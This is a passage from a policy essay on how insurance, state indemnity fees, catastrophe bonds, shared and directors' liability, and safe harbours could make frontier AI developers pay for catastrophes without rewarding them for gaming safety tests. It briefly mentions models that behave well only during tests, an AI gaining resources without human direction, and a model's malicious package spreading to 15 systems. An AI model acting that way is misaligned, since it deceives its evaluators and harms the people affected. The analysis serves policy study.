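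The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, since existing policies were already paying some claims and a separate market would develop as it had for cyberattacks. The small policies now on sale support their view on everyday losses. Catastrophe cover for frontier developers is different, because insurers have few customers to spread the risk across and no past disasters to learn from. They may also be unable to examine the most capable models. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted releases and outdated public benchmarks left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

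## Could the state, investors or directors carry what insurers cannot?

Private insurers could cover about $20 billion at most, so someone else would have to bear the rest of the loss from a disaster costing $200 billion or $2 trillion. Four proposals would pass that loss to the state, investors, rival developers or the company's own directors. State indemnity and catastrophe bonds would charge the developer before any harm occurs, so both need an estimate of the risk, and the developer could game that estimate.

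### A compulsory fee for state indemnity

In 2024, before recommending an industry mutual, Trout proposed that the government insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey.

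Trout argues that the government already carries much of this risk, because it cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let an essential industry fail. A fee would make developers contribute in advance, so it could cover even the risk of extinction, after which no government would exist to collect payment. Near-miss damages could cover that risk too, but only if a smaller accident came first.

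An accurate fee would deter even the developer with $200 billion that would otherwise game its test to save $5 billion, despite being liable for a $2 trillion disaster. The fee would be $2 billion if the developer did real safety work and $20 billion if it gamed the test, so gaming would leave it $13 billion worse off after the $5 billion saving.

Earlier government schemes set their fees crudely. Trout notes that the government calculated the fee for a nuclear plant by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower the fee only by designing a less powerful plant. Trout's own fee could have a similar weakness, because it would depend on the computing power used in training. In Trout's sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is from any model trained with a given amount. Two developers who used the same amount would then pay the same fee, even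 if only one had gamed its tests. Trout also mentions individualised fees, which would solve this if the experts could tell the two developers apart.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

The survey cannot pay experts for being right about a disaster that has never happened. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2004. Suppose the question is whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster:

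1. Each expert answers yes or no.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the experts will answer yes.
3. The organisers compare the actual share for each answer with the average prediction.
4. Experts score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and badly if it is less common. They also earn points for accurate predictions.

The score for giving an answer is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

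where the average is a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ predictions together and takes the $n$th root.

The rule works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose experts who believe the answer is yes predict that 50% of answers will be yes, those who believe it is no predict 20%, and both groups know this. An expert who believes yes expects half the answers to be yes but the geometric average of the predictions to be only 32%, because the other group's predictions lower it. This expert therefore expects yes to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction.

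| Expert's true belief | Expected share of yes answers | Expected average prediction of yes | Score for answering yes | Score for answering no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 32% | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| No | 20% | 24% | −0.18 | +0.09 |

Both kinds of expert expect to score higher by being honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain that this is true even of people who think they hold a minority view. A rule that rewarded the most popular answer would give those people a reason to lie.

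Weaver and Prelec tested the rule by asking people which items they recognised in a list where a third of the items were invented. People asked only to be honest claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items. Paying people 10 cents for each item they said they recognised raised this to 42%. In another group, which was offered the same 10 cents but also competed for $25 prizes for the best truth-serum scores, the figure was 14%.

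The prizes were deliberately large enough to outweigh the reward for lying. Someone in that last group who claimed to recognise everything would have earned about $4 more than an honest person, but the chance of a prize was worth about $8.

### What would stop developers from shading their estimates?

A developer would gain much more than $4 by lying. Suppose the fee for the $20 billion disaster in the running example depends on the average of 100 estimates. If a developer reports zero instead of its honest estimate of 1%, the average falls from 1% to 0.99% and its fee falls from $200 million to $198 million. An expert in the first row of the table loses about 0.7 points by lying, so the survey's reward would have to be nearly $3 million a point to outweigh the saving on a single training run. For a $2 trillion disaster, the reward would have to be 100 times as large.

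Trout suggests either raising the payments dramatically or ignoring a developer's own survey estimate when setting its fee. Under the second option, a developer could not lower its own fee by understating the risk, but it could raise its competitors' fees by overstating the risk. Trout expects this temptation to undermine any agreement among developers to report low figures. The same temptation could also push the estimates too high.

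The other safeguards are fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of independent experts. The majority matters because honesty is a person's best strategy only if they expect most others to be honest. In the experiment, one group was paid only for recognising items, and so many of its members exaggerated that claiming to know an invented item would have scored better than admitting ignorance.

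Finding enough independent experts may be difficult, since many outside testers used to work for the developers. A small survey could also reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents in which one would expect to score −0.45 for honesty and +0.30 for lying. The number of respondents needed for honesty to score better than lying depends on their prior beliefs, which the organisers do not know. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version of the scoring method that rewards honesty with three or more respondents, but only for questions with two possible answers.

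Even if every expert were honest, the survey could miss a gamed test. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 54% of the people paid for truthful answers claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammatical term. They had probably confused it with "interjection" and believed what they said. Experts who trusted a gamed score would make the same kind of mistake, and the truth serum could reward them for it. The developer that games the test in the running example would then pay a fee of $20 million instead of $200 million.

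The developer's own staff might know that the score was false. Trout includes them in the survey partly because they can report a risk without revealing the secrets behind it. But they have the strongest reason to lie, and each independent expert the government adds to guard against that reduces an honest insider's effect on the average.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with many contributors. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would choose which to support, and the government would add to their contributions. Under the standard formula, a project that receives contributions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ ends up with

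$$\left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots\right)^2$$

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project gets no public money, but if four developers give $1 million each, it gets $12 million of public money, for a total of $16 million. This arrangement favours research that helps the whole industry, such as better ways to detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

The formula also rewards fraud, as Trout acknowledges. One developer could give the same $4 million through four supposedly separate donors and collect the $12 million. Trout expects projects to need little vetting because developers will support whatever lowers their fees. But that would include research that only makes models look safer to the surveyed experts.

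### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If an event defined in the contract (the trigger) occurred, the entity would release some or all of the money to cover the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims would avoid the risk West Virginia faced with its mining bonds, that a guarantor might become insolvent.

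The proposal guesses that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average, and that they would want four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain. The coupon would therefore be

$$2\% + (4 \text{ to } 6) \times 2\% = 10\% \text{ to } 14\%$$

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. AI Frontiers suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory. Even $5 billion would cover only a quarter of the loss in the running example.

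To encourage safety, each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index" of its audited safety practices. This would have little effect at first, because a developer paying $10 million a year could save at most that much by improving its score, while gaming saves $90 million in the running example. With $5 billion of bonds and a 10% coupon, five developers would each pay about $100 million a year, so an accurate index could affect their decisions.

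The index would be another surrogate metric. AI Frontiers proposes building it from the work of organisations that already test models for dangerous capabilities, so a developer that gamed its score could lower its coupon as well as satisfy the regulator. Investors would have a reason to check the index, because they would lose their money if it were wrong. But each might own only a small part of a bond, and AI Frontiers suggests they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, which would probably fall after an AI disaster. Investors protected in this way have less reason to pay for a careful inspection.

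### The trigger as a measure

A bond also needs a definition of catastrophe. AI Frontiers describes three kinds of trigger:

- **Court-awarded damages.** These match the actual loss well, but victims and investors could wait years for a judgment.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human direction. This would allow quick payment, but the event might not be a catastrophe.
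- **Total losses from AI across the industry.** Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with the others.

The 2026 break-ins show how hard it would be to choose a measurable event. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems and caused no catastrophe, but a threshold of ten infected systems would have released the investors' money. A threshold of 10,000 might miss an attack on a single power company. As a compromise, AI Frontiers suggests that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it.

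Developers could also game the choice of trigger. A developer that bought a bond only because the law required it would want a narrow trigger, since investors charge less to cover an event they think unlikely. It could then meet the requirement with a cheap bond that would pay nothing in most disasters. To prevent this, a regulator would have to approve the trigger's wording, which would require predicting which disasters were likely.

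### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making rival developers pay whatever a failed developer could not. The proposal is based on the state associations that make insurance companies cover an insolvent competitor's claims. Rivals would normally pay only after the responsible company had lost everything it owned, whereas the nuclear industry's pooled layer starts once the private insurance runs out.

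Suppose a developer with $5 billion could cause the $20 billion disaster in the running example, and four rivals would split the remaining $15 billion equally. The scheme does not change the developer's costs, so gaming the test is still $45 million cheaper for it than real safety work. But gaming raises the rivals' combined expected payments from $15 million to $150 million. They could pay the developer $45 million to do the real work and still save $90 million.

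No rival would pay for that alone, because each would save only about $34 million. Friedman expects developers to agree with one another on safety practices, outside audits and sharing safety technology, and would add an antitrust exemption to permit this. They might also form a mutual insurer. The developers' engineers could probably recognise a gamed test more easily than an insurance company could, if they had access to rivals' unreleased models.

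Friedman would divide the bill by each company's riskiness, using a formula based on figures such as computing power, number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and revenue from AI. These figures are harder to fake than a test score, but they mostly measure size, so a careful company would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Friedman also criticises safety rules based on parameter counts, because new designs may reach dangerous capabilities with smaller models. The same criticism applies to this formula. Adding safety scores to it would reward care if the scores were accurate, but would give developers another reason to game them.

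Friedman considers letting a company survive in exceptional cases, for example if it was close to a major safety breakthrough. Its rivals would then pay before it had lost everything, perhaps through loans to the company. This exception would weaken the company's reason to be careful, and many developers could claim to be close to a breakthrough.

The scheme also depends on courts holding developers liable. Friedman accepts that if they rarely do, rivals will have little to fear. Even when courts do, victims can recover no more than the rivals' combined wealth. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and liability for that amount would bankrupt the whole industry. Trout, who by 2025 preferred insurance, wrote that the alternatives seemed to be trying to recreate what insurance already does.

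### Making directors pay

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable to victims if their company wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically. Directors could never pay for much of the damage, so the purpose is to influence their decisions beforehand.

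Suppose a director has $50 million outside the company. In the running example, gaming raises the chance of losing it from 0.1% to 1%, which adds $450,000 to the director's expected loss. Gaming also saves the company $90 million. A director who owns 0.1% of the company gains $90,000 and would be better off insisting on real safety work. One who owns 1% gains $900,000, which is more than the added expected loss, but the threat might still deter that director, because most people would pay a good deal to avoid even a small chance of losing all their savings. For the threat to have much effect, the law would have to stop companies from insuring their directors against this liability.

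Under the rule as Ramakrishnan describes it, however, directors can escape personal liability by hiring evaluators. The rule doesn't require them to act on the findings, although victims could use an ignored warning to show that the company was negligent. A developer might therefore choose evaluators who were unlikely to find much. After a disaster, the court would have to decide whether the evaluators had been competent and independent enough, which could be as difficult as deciding whether the developer had gamed its test.

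Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors liable if their company left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer was using and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster. Directors could not satisfy this rule merely by hiring evaluators. The rule would not help if every developer had skipped the precaution, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change to liability law would be enough without regulation in advance.

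### Who loses if the estimate is wrong?

| | State indemnity | Catastrophe bonds | Shared liability | Directors' liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who covers the loss | Government | Investors | Rival developers | Officers and directors |
| When the developer pays | Before each training run | Every year | After a disaster, until it has nothing left | After a disaster, alongside its directors |
| What the scheme relies on | Surveyed estimates of risk | A safety index and a trigger | A formula for dividing the bill | A judgment of the evaluators' independence |
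| How gaming could return | A false score misleads the experts | A false score lowers the coupon | Safety scores enter the formula | The company hires lenient evaluators |

State indemnity and catastrophe bonds would both charge developers in advance for a risk that nobody can observe, so someone would again have to estimate it from surrogate metrics. Whoever makes the estimate will look for gaming more carefully if they lose money when they get it wrong. Under Trout's scheme, the experts would collect their survey payments long before any disaster, and taxpayers would bear the cost of an underestimate. Bond investors would risk their own money, but many would know little about AI. Rival developers understand the technology and stand to lose billions, so they are best placed to catch a false score.

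Rival developers could help pay only for disasters that the industry could survive. Of the four options, only the state fee would charge developers anything for the risk of human extinction, and nobody would lose money by setting it too low.

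## How could a developer game liability itself?

A developer cannot reduce what it pays for a disaster by improving a test score, but it can make it harder for victims to prove the harm, trace it to the model or collect damages. Any of these can reduce what it pays without making the model safer.

In the running example, suppose that victims of the $20 billion disaster would win in court 80% of the time, but only 40% if the developer had kept little evidence.

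| Developer's expected total | Real safety | Gaming the test |
|---|---|---|
| Victims win 80% of the time | $116 million | $170 million |
| Victims win 40% of the time | $108 million | $90 million |
| Gain from keeping little evidence | $8 million | $80 million |

If a developer keeps little evidence, gaming the test again becomes cheaper than making its model safe. Keeping little evidence is also worth ten times as much to a developer that games its test as to a careful one, because the gaming developer's model is ten times as likely to cause the disaster.

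### Choosing not to know

Makers of toxic products have long had a reason to avoid evidence of harm. Wagner (1997) reported in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available, and partly blamed the courts. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce studies showing that it can cause cancer. Victims can rarely afford those studies. Government laboratories had tested only 308 substances for cancer in animals by 1987, and each study took six to eight years.

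A manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does research may give victims' lawyers the evidence they need, and not all courts protect a company for having tested thoroughly.

Wagner's argument is strongest for harms that appear slowly and have many possible causes. If an AI system shuts down a hospital's computers, everyone can see the damage immediately. But victims may lack evidence that a particular model made the attack possible, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

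Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to face the same temptation. A record of careful investigation can help a company in court, but it can also show that the model caused the harm and that managers knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Regulators can order chemical and car makers to produce tests and reports, but Ramakrishnan considers the regulation of frontier AI too weak to require them.

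Suppose a developer could spend $5 million investigating an odd result and thereby reduce the chance of the disaster from 0.15% to 0.1%, preventing $10 million of expected harm. But if the investigation's records also raised the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 80%, the developer's expected damages would rise from $12 million to $16 million. Including the cost of the investigation, the developer would be $9 million worse off.

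Under strict liability, a developer most wants to avoid proof that its model caused the harm, while under negligence it has more reason to avoid records of what its managers knew. Even under strict liability, a jury that saw those records could award more for pain and suffering or add punitive damages.

Strict liability also gives victims' lawyers less reason to investigate how the developer tested its model. Such investigations have exposed dangerous products in other industries, and Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits helped start car recalls. Strict liability might therefore make victims' cases easier to win but leave more gamed scores undiscovered.

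### Making ignorance expensive

Wagner proposed that courts presume a product caused the victim's illness if the manufacturer had not done a minimum of safety testing. The victim would have to show only exposure to the product and a serious harm that it might plausibly have caused. The manufacturer could then try to prove that the product did not cause the harm. In the example, if failing to investigate also gave victims an 80% chance of winning, the developer would investigate, because it would expect to pay $21 million with the investigation, including its cost, and $24 million without it.

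The proposal would also give manufacturers immunity from suit if they run a comprehensive set of tests and find their product safe. For AI, that would let a developer escape liability with a gamed score. The presumption is safer to adopt for AI, although the list of minimum tests would itself be a surrogate metric that a developer could satisfy with weak tests. *The Knowledge Remedy*, by the law professor Alexandra Lahav, says that defendants in product cases gain by limiting or manipulating their studies as well as by not running them. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) builds on Lahav's work and argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

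Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that loses a case and had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. As with a penalty for hiding a near miss, the amount would have to be large. If hiding evidence halves the victims' chance of winning, the award must at least double to cancel the benefit. Doubling is practical for a $10 million injury, but it would raise the award for the $20 billion disaster to $40 billion, and a developer with $20 billion could not pay the extra.

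Ramakrishnan would therefore add a legal duty to investigate and give independent outsiders the power to check before anyone is hurt. A developer could still investigate badly, but it could no longer save money by not investigating.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic about records, arguing that thorough safety documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure. They cite supporting research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry. The argument works well for a careful developer facing a negligence claim, since its records are its defence. Records are much less useful under strict liability, where care is no defence, and a developer that gamed its tests would still want no record of it. But if careful developers all kept full records, a jury might reasonably be suspicious of a developer that had none.

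Courts can also penalise a refusal to hand over records, though they can order disclosure only of records that exist. Under the AI Liability Directive, which the European Union proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The EU's AI Act gives regulators access to the internal documents of companies with the most capable models, but Kierans and colleagues note that victims may not see them.

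### Open weights and missing logs

A company that runs its model on its own servers can log what each user does. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model privately, and victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that the attacker used the model. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer may therefore have a financial reason to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier.

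Suppose that keeping the model on the company's servers carries a 0.1% chance of the $20 billion disaster, and that victims would have an 80% chance of tracing it to the model. If publishing the weights doubles the chance of disaster but lowers the chance of tracing it from 80% to 30%, expected harm rises from $20 million to $40 million, while the developer's expected damages fall from $16 million to $12 million.

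Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law counteracts this because a jury might find it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights without a good reason. Judges also tend to demand less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still made the defendant pay in full. This leniency helps victims most when they know whose model the attacker used and the only uncertainty is whether more care would have prevented the attack. It helps less if the attacker could have used any of five published models.

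Publishing weights lets outside researchers examine a model for faults, so it is not necessarily an attempt to avoid liability. A company that keeps its weights private can also make harms hard to trace to its model by deleting its logs after a few days and citing its users' privacy.

### Liability in proportion to probability

Civil courts normally award full damages if the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and nothing otherwise. Suppose five developers have equal shares of the market and victims cannot tell whose model an attacker used. Each developer is 20% likely to be responsible, so none of them pays. If a company's probability is always below 50%, it never pays, and liability gives it no reason to take care. Economists call this problem "recurring misses" (Ben-Shahar, 1997, *Causation and Forseeability*).

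Courts can instead make each company pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court did this for makers of the drug DES, using their market shares. The table applies both methods to the five developers, four of which do real safety work. It assumes that they can all pay and that nobody can trace a disaster to a particular model.

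| How the court treats the fifth developer | Total with real safety | Total with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing, because its market share is below 50% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Pays 20% of every disaster, its market share | $120 million | $66 million |
| Pays according to the true probability that it was responsible | $120 million | $210 million |

Dividing liability by market share does not stop gaming here, because the fifth developer pays for only a fifth of the extra harm it causes. This method suited the DES cases because the companies sold essentially the same drug, but AI models with equal numbers of users can carry very different risks. To deter gaming, the court would have to recognise that the fifth model was ten times as dangerous as each of the others, and therefore responsible for about 71% of disasters. If the court judged this from the developers' test scores,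 the fifth developer could reduce its damages by gaming its score.

Proportional liability would at least give developers a reason to keep logs. Under the 50% rule, logs can only hurt a developer that would otherwise escape liability. If a developer had to pay a share of the damages from every untraceable disaster, logs showing that the attacker did not use its model could save it billions of dollars. But Wagner warns that proportional liability could make companies even less willing to test their products, if only companies with no test results could be sure of escaping liability.

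Ben-Shahar also describes a proposal by Ariel Porat and Alex Stein to hold liable whoever created the uncertainty or could best have prevented it. A developer that deleted its logs would then be liable because it had deleted them. The proposal fits AI well, although a legislature would have to decide whether publishing weights counts as creating uncertainty.

Sometimes everyone knows which companies were involved but not how to divide the loss. In Ben-Shahar's example, one fire has a 10% chance of destroying a field by itself, another has a 20% chance, and together they have a 50% chance. The extra 20 percentage points come from the combination of the two fires. Similarly, an attacker might use one company's model to find a software flaw and another's to exploit it. Each company could argue that its model would have been fairly harmless without the other.

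### Keeping the money out of reach

A developer can arrange its business so that, if it loses in court, someone else pays the damages or they go unpaid. For example, it could release its model through a subsidiary with only $1 billion in assets, much as some manufacturers seem to have left hazardous work to small firms. Gaming the test would then cost the subsidiary less than making the model safe, however rich its parent was.

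A developer can also require its business customers to repay any damages it owes. If customers agreed to cover 60% of the loss, the developer would bear only 40% and have less to lose by gaming the metric. Customers could demand a lower price in return, but to judge the right discount they would have to know how dangerous the model was, and a gamed score would mislead them too.

Arbitration clauses move disputes from public courts to private hearings and often stop users from suing as a group. They matter less for catastrophes such as an attack on a power grid, because most victims would not have agreed to the developer's terms.

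Confidential settlements can protect a developer from later victims' claims. Suppose 50 families each have a $10 million claim, and the first family's lawyers have found messages that would raise the others' chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Keeping those messages secret would reduce the developer's expected payout to the other 49 families by $98 million, so it could afford to offer the first family far more than its claim was worth.

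Tsalidis's ARCH Act, the draft law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, would block some of these methods.

| Method | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| Releasing the model through a subsidiary | The parent is liable too, if it has day-to-day authority over developing, testing or releasing models |
| Making customers cover the damages | Void |
| Waivers, limits on liability and arbitration clauses | Void for claims under the Act |
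| Confidential settlements | Not mentioned |
| Keeping too little money to pay | No required insurance or minimum capital |
| Keeping no usage logs | No required logs |

Under the draft's rule on parent companies, a parent that takes charge of its subsidiary's safety testing would be liable, while one that merely owns the shares and stays out of daily management might not be. This gives a cautious parent a reason to supervise less. The draft also applies only to companies that have done a training run above a set amount of computation, provisionally $10^{26}$ operations. A developer could stay just below that threshold by training more efficiently, and its model might be just as dangerous.

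The ban on passing liability to others may be too broad. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act, which, read literally, includes an insurance policy. A state that wanted to require developers to buy insurance would also have to exempt insurance from the ban. The ban on arbitration clauses may have little effect, since the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out such clauses.

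The draft's largest gap is that it has no capital requirement. It would therefore do little to stop a small independent developer from gaming its tests if the developer could not pay damages.

### Lobbying for a limit

A developer can also try to change the law. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. The ARCH Act would impose strict liability at similar thresholds. The bill's protection would cover cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. According to Quartz (2026), a developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

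Such a law would again make gaming the metrics cheaper than real safety for every developer it covered and every model they later released, unless victims could prove recklessness.

Not all developers want this. Anthropic opposed the bill, saying that good legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The federal government has also resisted exemptions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that making AI companies liable for what they build was the "best way to guarantee safety" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

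### Gaming a metric compared with gaming liability

A few engineers can game a test shortly before a release, and the company benefits as soon as the regulator lets it sell the model. Setting up subsidiaries takes longer. Changing a state's law takes longer still and may fail, but either could protect the company for years. Not keeping records is the easiest, because it saves money.

Subsidiaries, customer contracts and bills are fairly easy to detect, since they leave documents that outsiders can find. But most of them are legal, so detection does not stop them. A gamed test is harder to spot, but engineers know about it, the training data may show it, and an independent tester can repeat the test. A study that nobody ran is the hardest to detect. Even a full search of the company's files would not reveal what the study would have found, and a regulator would notice the gap only if it had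 specified beforehand which studies and logs should exist.

Gaming a test instead of doing the safety work raises the risk directly. Moving money into a different company does not change the model, but it raises the risk later by removing a reason to take precautions, including those that no test measures. A developer shielded from liability this way would still have to do the safety work required by the regulator's tests, if those tests were accurate and hard to game. Avoiding evidence is more dangerous than moving money, because it can leave even well-meaning managers unaware of a fault they would have fixed.

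The same developers are likely to game both tests and liability, since a developer with a dangerous model gains the most from avoiding damages. A regulator that finds deleted logs or an underfunded subsidiary therefore has good reason to repeat that developer's tests.

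## Does meeting the regulator's metrics protect a developer from liability?

Under ordinary American law, a company that meets a regulator's requirements can still lose a lawsuit. But some federal statutes bar suits over products that an agency has approved, and legislators have proposed similar protection for AI developers. A compliance defence, which protects a defendant because it met the regulator's requirements, would remove liability as a backstop for any developer that passed its tests by gaming them.

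### Compliance as evidence

Satisfying a regulator does not generally make a company immune from liability, as Shavell notes. American courts treat most safety regulations like speed limits. A driver who keeps to the limit in thick fog may still be negligent, because a careful driver would go slower. In most states, a company that breaks a safety rule and causes the kind of harm the rule exists to prevent is negligent without further argument. But a company that obeyed the rule has only useful evidence, like OpenAI's test results in *Raine*.

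The Supreme Court took this approach to nuclear safety in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Plutonium from the Oklahoma fuel plant where Karen Silkwood worked had contaminated her and her home. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the company had broken its rules only by failing to record the dates of two urine samples. A jury still awarded Silkwood's estate $10 million in punitive damages, and the Court held that federal safety regulation did not bar such an award.

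Since Congress amended the law in 1988, federal appeals courts have held that a nuclear operator meets its duty of care if it keeps radiation doses within federal limits. Those limits apply to the radiation that reaches people, so after an accident an operator could not defend itself by citing a low estimate of core damage frequency.

### When federal approval bars a lawsuit

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) barred a family's main claims against the maker of a balloon catheter. The catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure in 1996, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter under its strictest process, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. The statute on medical devices forbids states from imposing safety requirements that differ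 from the FDA's, and the Court counted a jury's verdict as a state requirement.

The Court reached the opposite result for drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost a forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with the nausea drug Phenergan. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but the Court upheld a verdict of more than $6 million for Levine. The statute on prescription drugs has no clause like the one on devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

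If a federal agency approved AI models, the effect on lawsuits would therefore depend heavily on how Congress worded the statute. A statute that barred lawsuits could even protect a developer that won approval by deceit. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws alleged that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue over fraud on the agency because punishing it was the FDA's job. By the same reasoning, victims of an AI disaster might be unable to sue a developer for gaming a regulator's test, even if they could prove it.

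### Why a compliance defence brings back the reward for gaming

In the running example, gaming the test saves $90 million but adds $180 million to a fully liable developer's expected damages. A complete compliance defence removes those damages, so gaming becomes the cheaper choice again. This would be true even if liability were strict, the developer were rich and the harm were easy to trace.

Weaker forms of protection do less damage:

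| Legal effect of passing the test | Real safety, total | Gaming, total |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | $100 million | $10 million |
| Presumption of care, which victims overturn in 30% of gaming cases | $100 million | $70 million |
| Strict liability, with damages cut by 30% | $114 million | $150 million |
| Strict liability, with no reduction | $120 million | $210 million |

The presumption makes gaming unprofitable only if victims can overturn it more than 45% of the time, the same threshold as in a negligence court. Reducing damages instead keeps real safety cheaper than gaming as long as the reduction is less than half. Even then, the developer that gamed its test benefits most. A 30% reduction saves it $60 million, compared with $6 million for the careful developer.

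A legislature could deny the defence to any developer that gamed the test. Victims would then have to prove the gaming, which is about as hard as overturning the presumption. The exception also wouldn't apply if the developer tested honestly but the model hid a dangerous tendency.

### The case for a safe harbour

The best economic argument for a compliance defence, which supporters often call a safe harbour, starts from the mistakes courts make. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms deciding whether to build a nuclear plant or launch a drug. Because courts sometimes hold safe firms liable by mistake, some safe firms stay out of the market. Society loses a lot when the product would have helped people who do not pay for it and the government cannot subsidise the firm instead.

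A regulator can reduce this loss by judging each design beforehand and limiting the damages for those it finds safe. In the model, a complete safe harbour is best when the benefits to society are large enough. When they are smaller, courts should still hold approved firms liable but award lower damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes.

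The regulator in their model also makes mistakes, but firms cannot influence those mistakes, and every unsafe firm has the same chance of passing as safe. A frontier developer can raise that chance by gaming the test, and a developer with a dangerous AI model has the most to gain from doing so. The case for complete protection also depends on unsafe firms doing more good than harm even without precautions. An AI model worth $140 million to society, with $200 million of expected harm because its developer gamed the test, would not meet that condition.

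A complete defence could still persuade a careful developer to release a useful model that it would otherwise withhold. In the running example, the defence saves the developer $20 million in expected damages, plus legal costs. But if it led the developer to game its test instead of doing real safety work, society would be $90 million worse off.

A safe harbour might also persuade developers to accept standards they would otherwise resist. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes two possible bargains. In one, developers accept a central regulator in return for full protection from liability or a firm cap on it. In the other, they earn protection by following the industry's best practices. Under the second, a start-up that thought it had found a better method could ignore those practices and rely on insurance.

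Ball would ideally like a central regulator to set standards easy enough for every developer to meet. If meeting an easy standard gave complete protection from liability, a developer would have little financial reason to do more, and might not even need to game the test. Ball concedes that liability alone only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If that is right, a safe harbour would weaken deterrence less than the running example suggests.

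### Safe-harbour bills for AI

California's SB 813 began as a nearly complete safe harbour. Private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and a certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators weakened this protection twice before the bill became law:

| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit |
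|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence could overturn |
| Law, September 2026 | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

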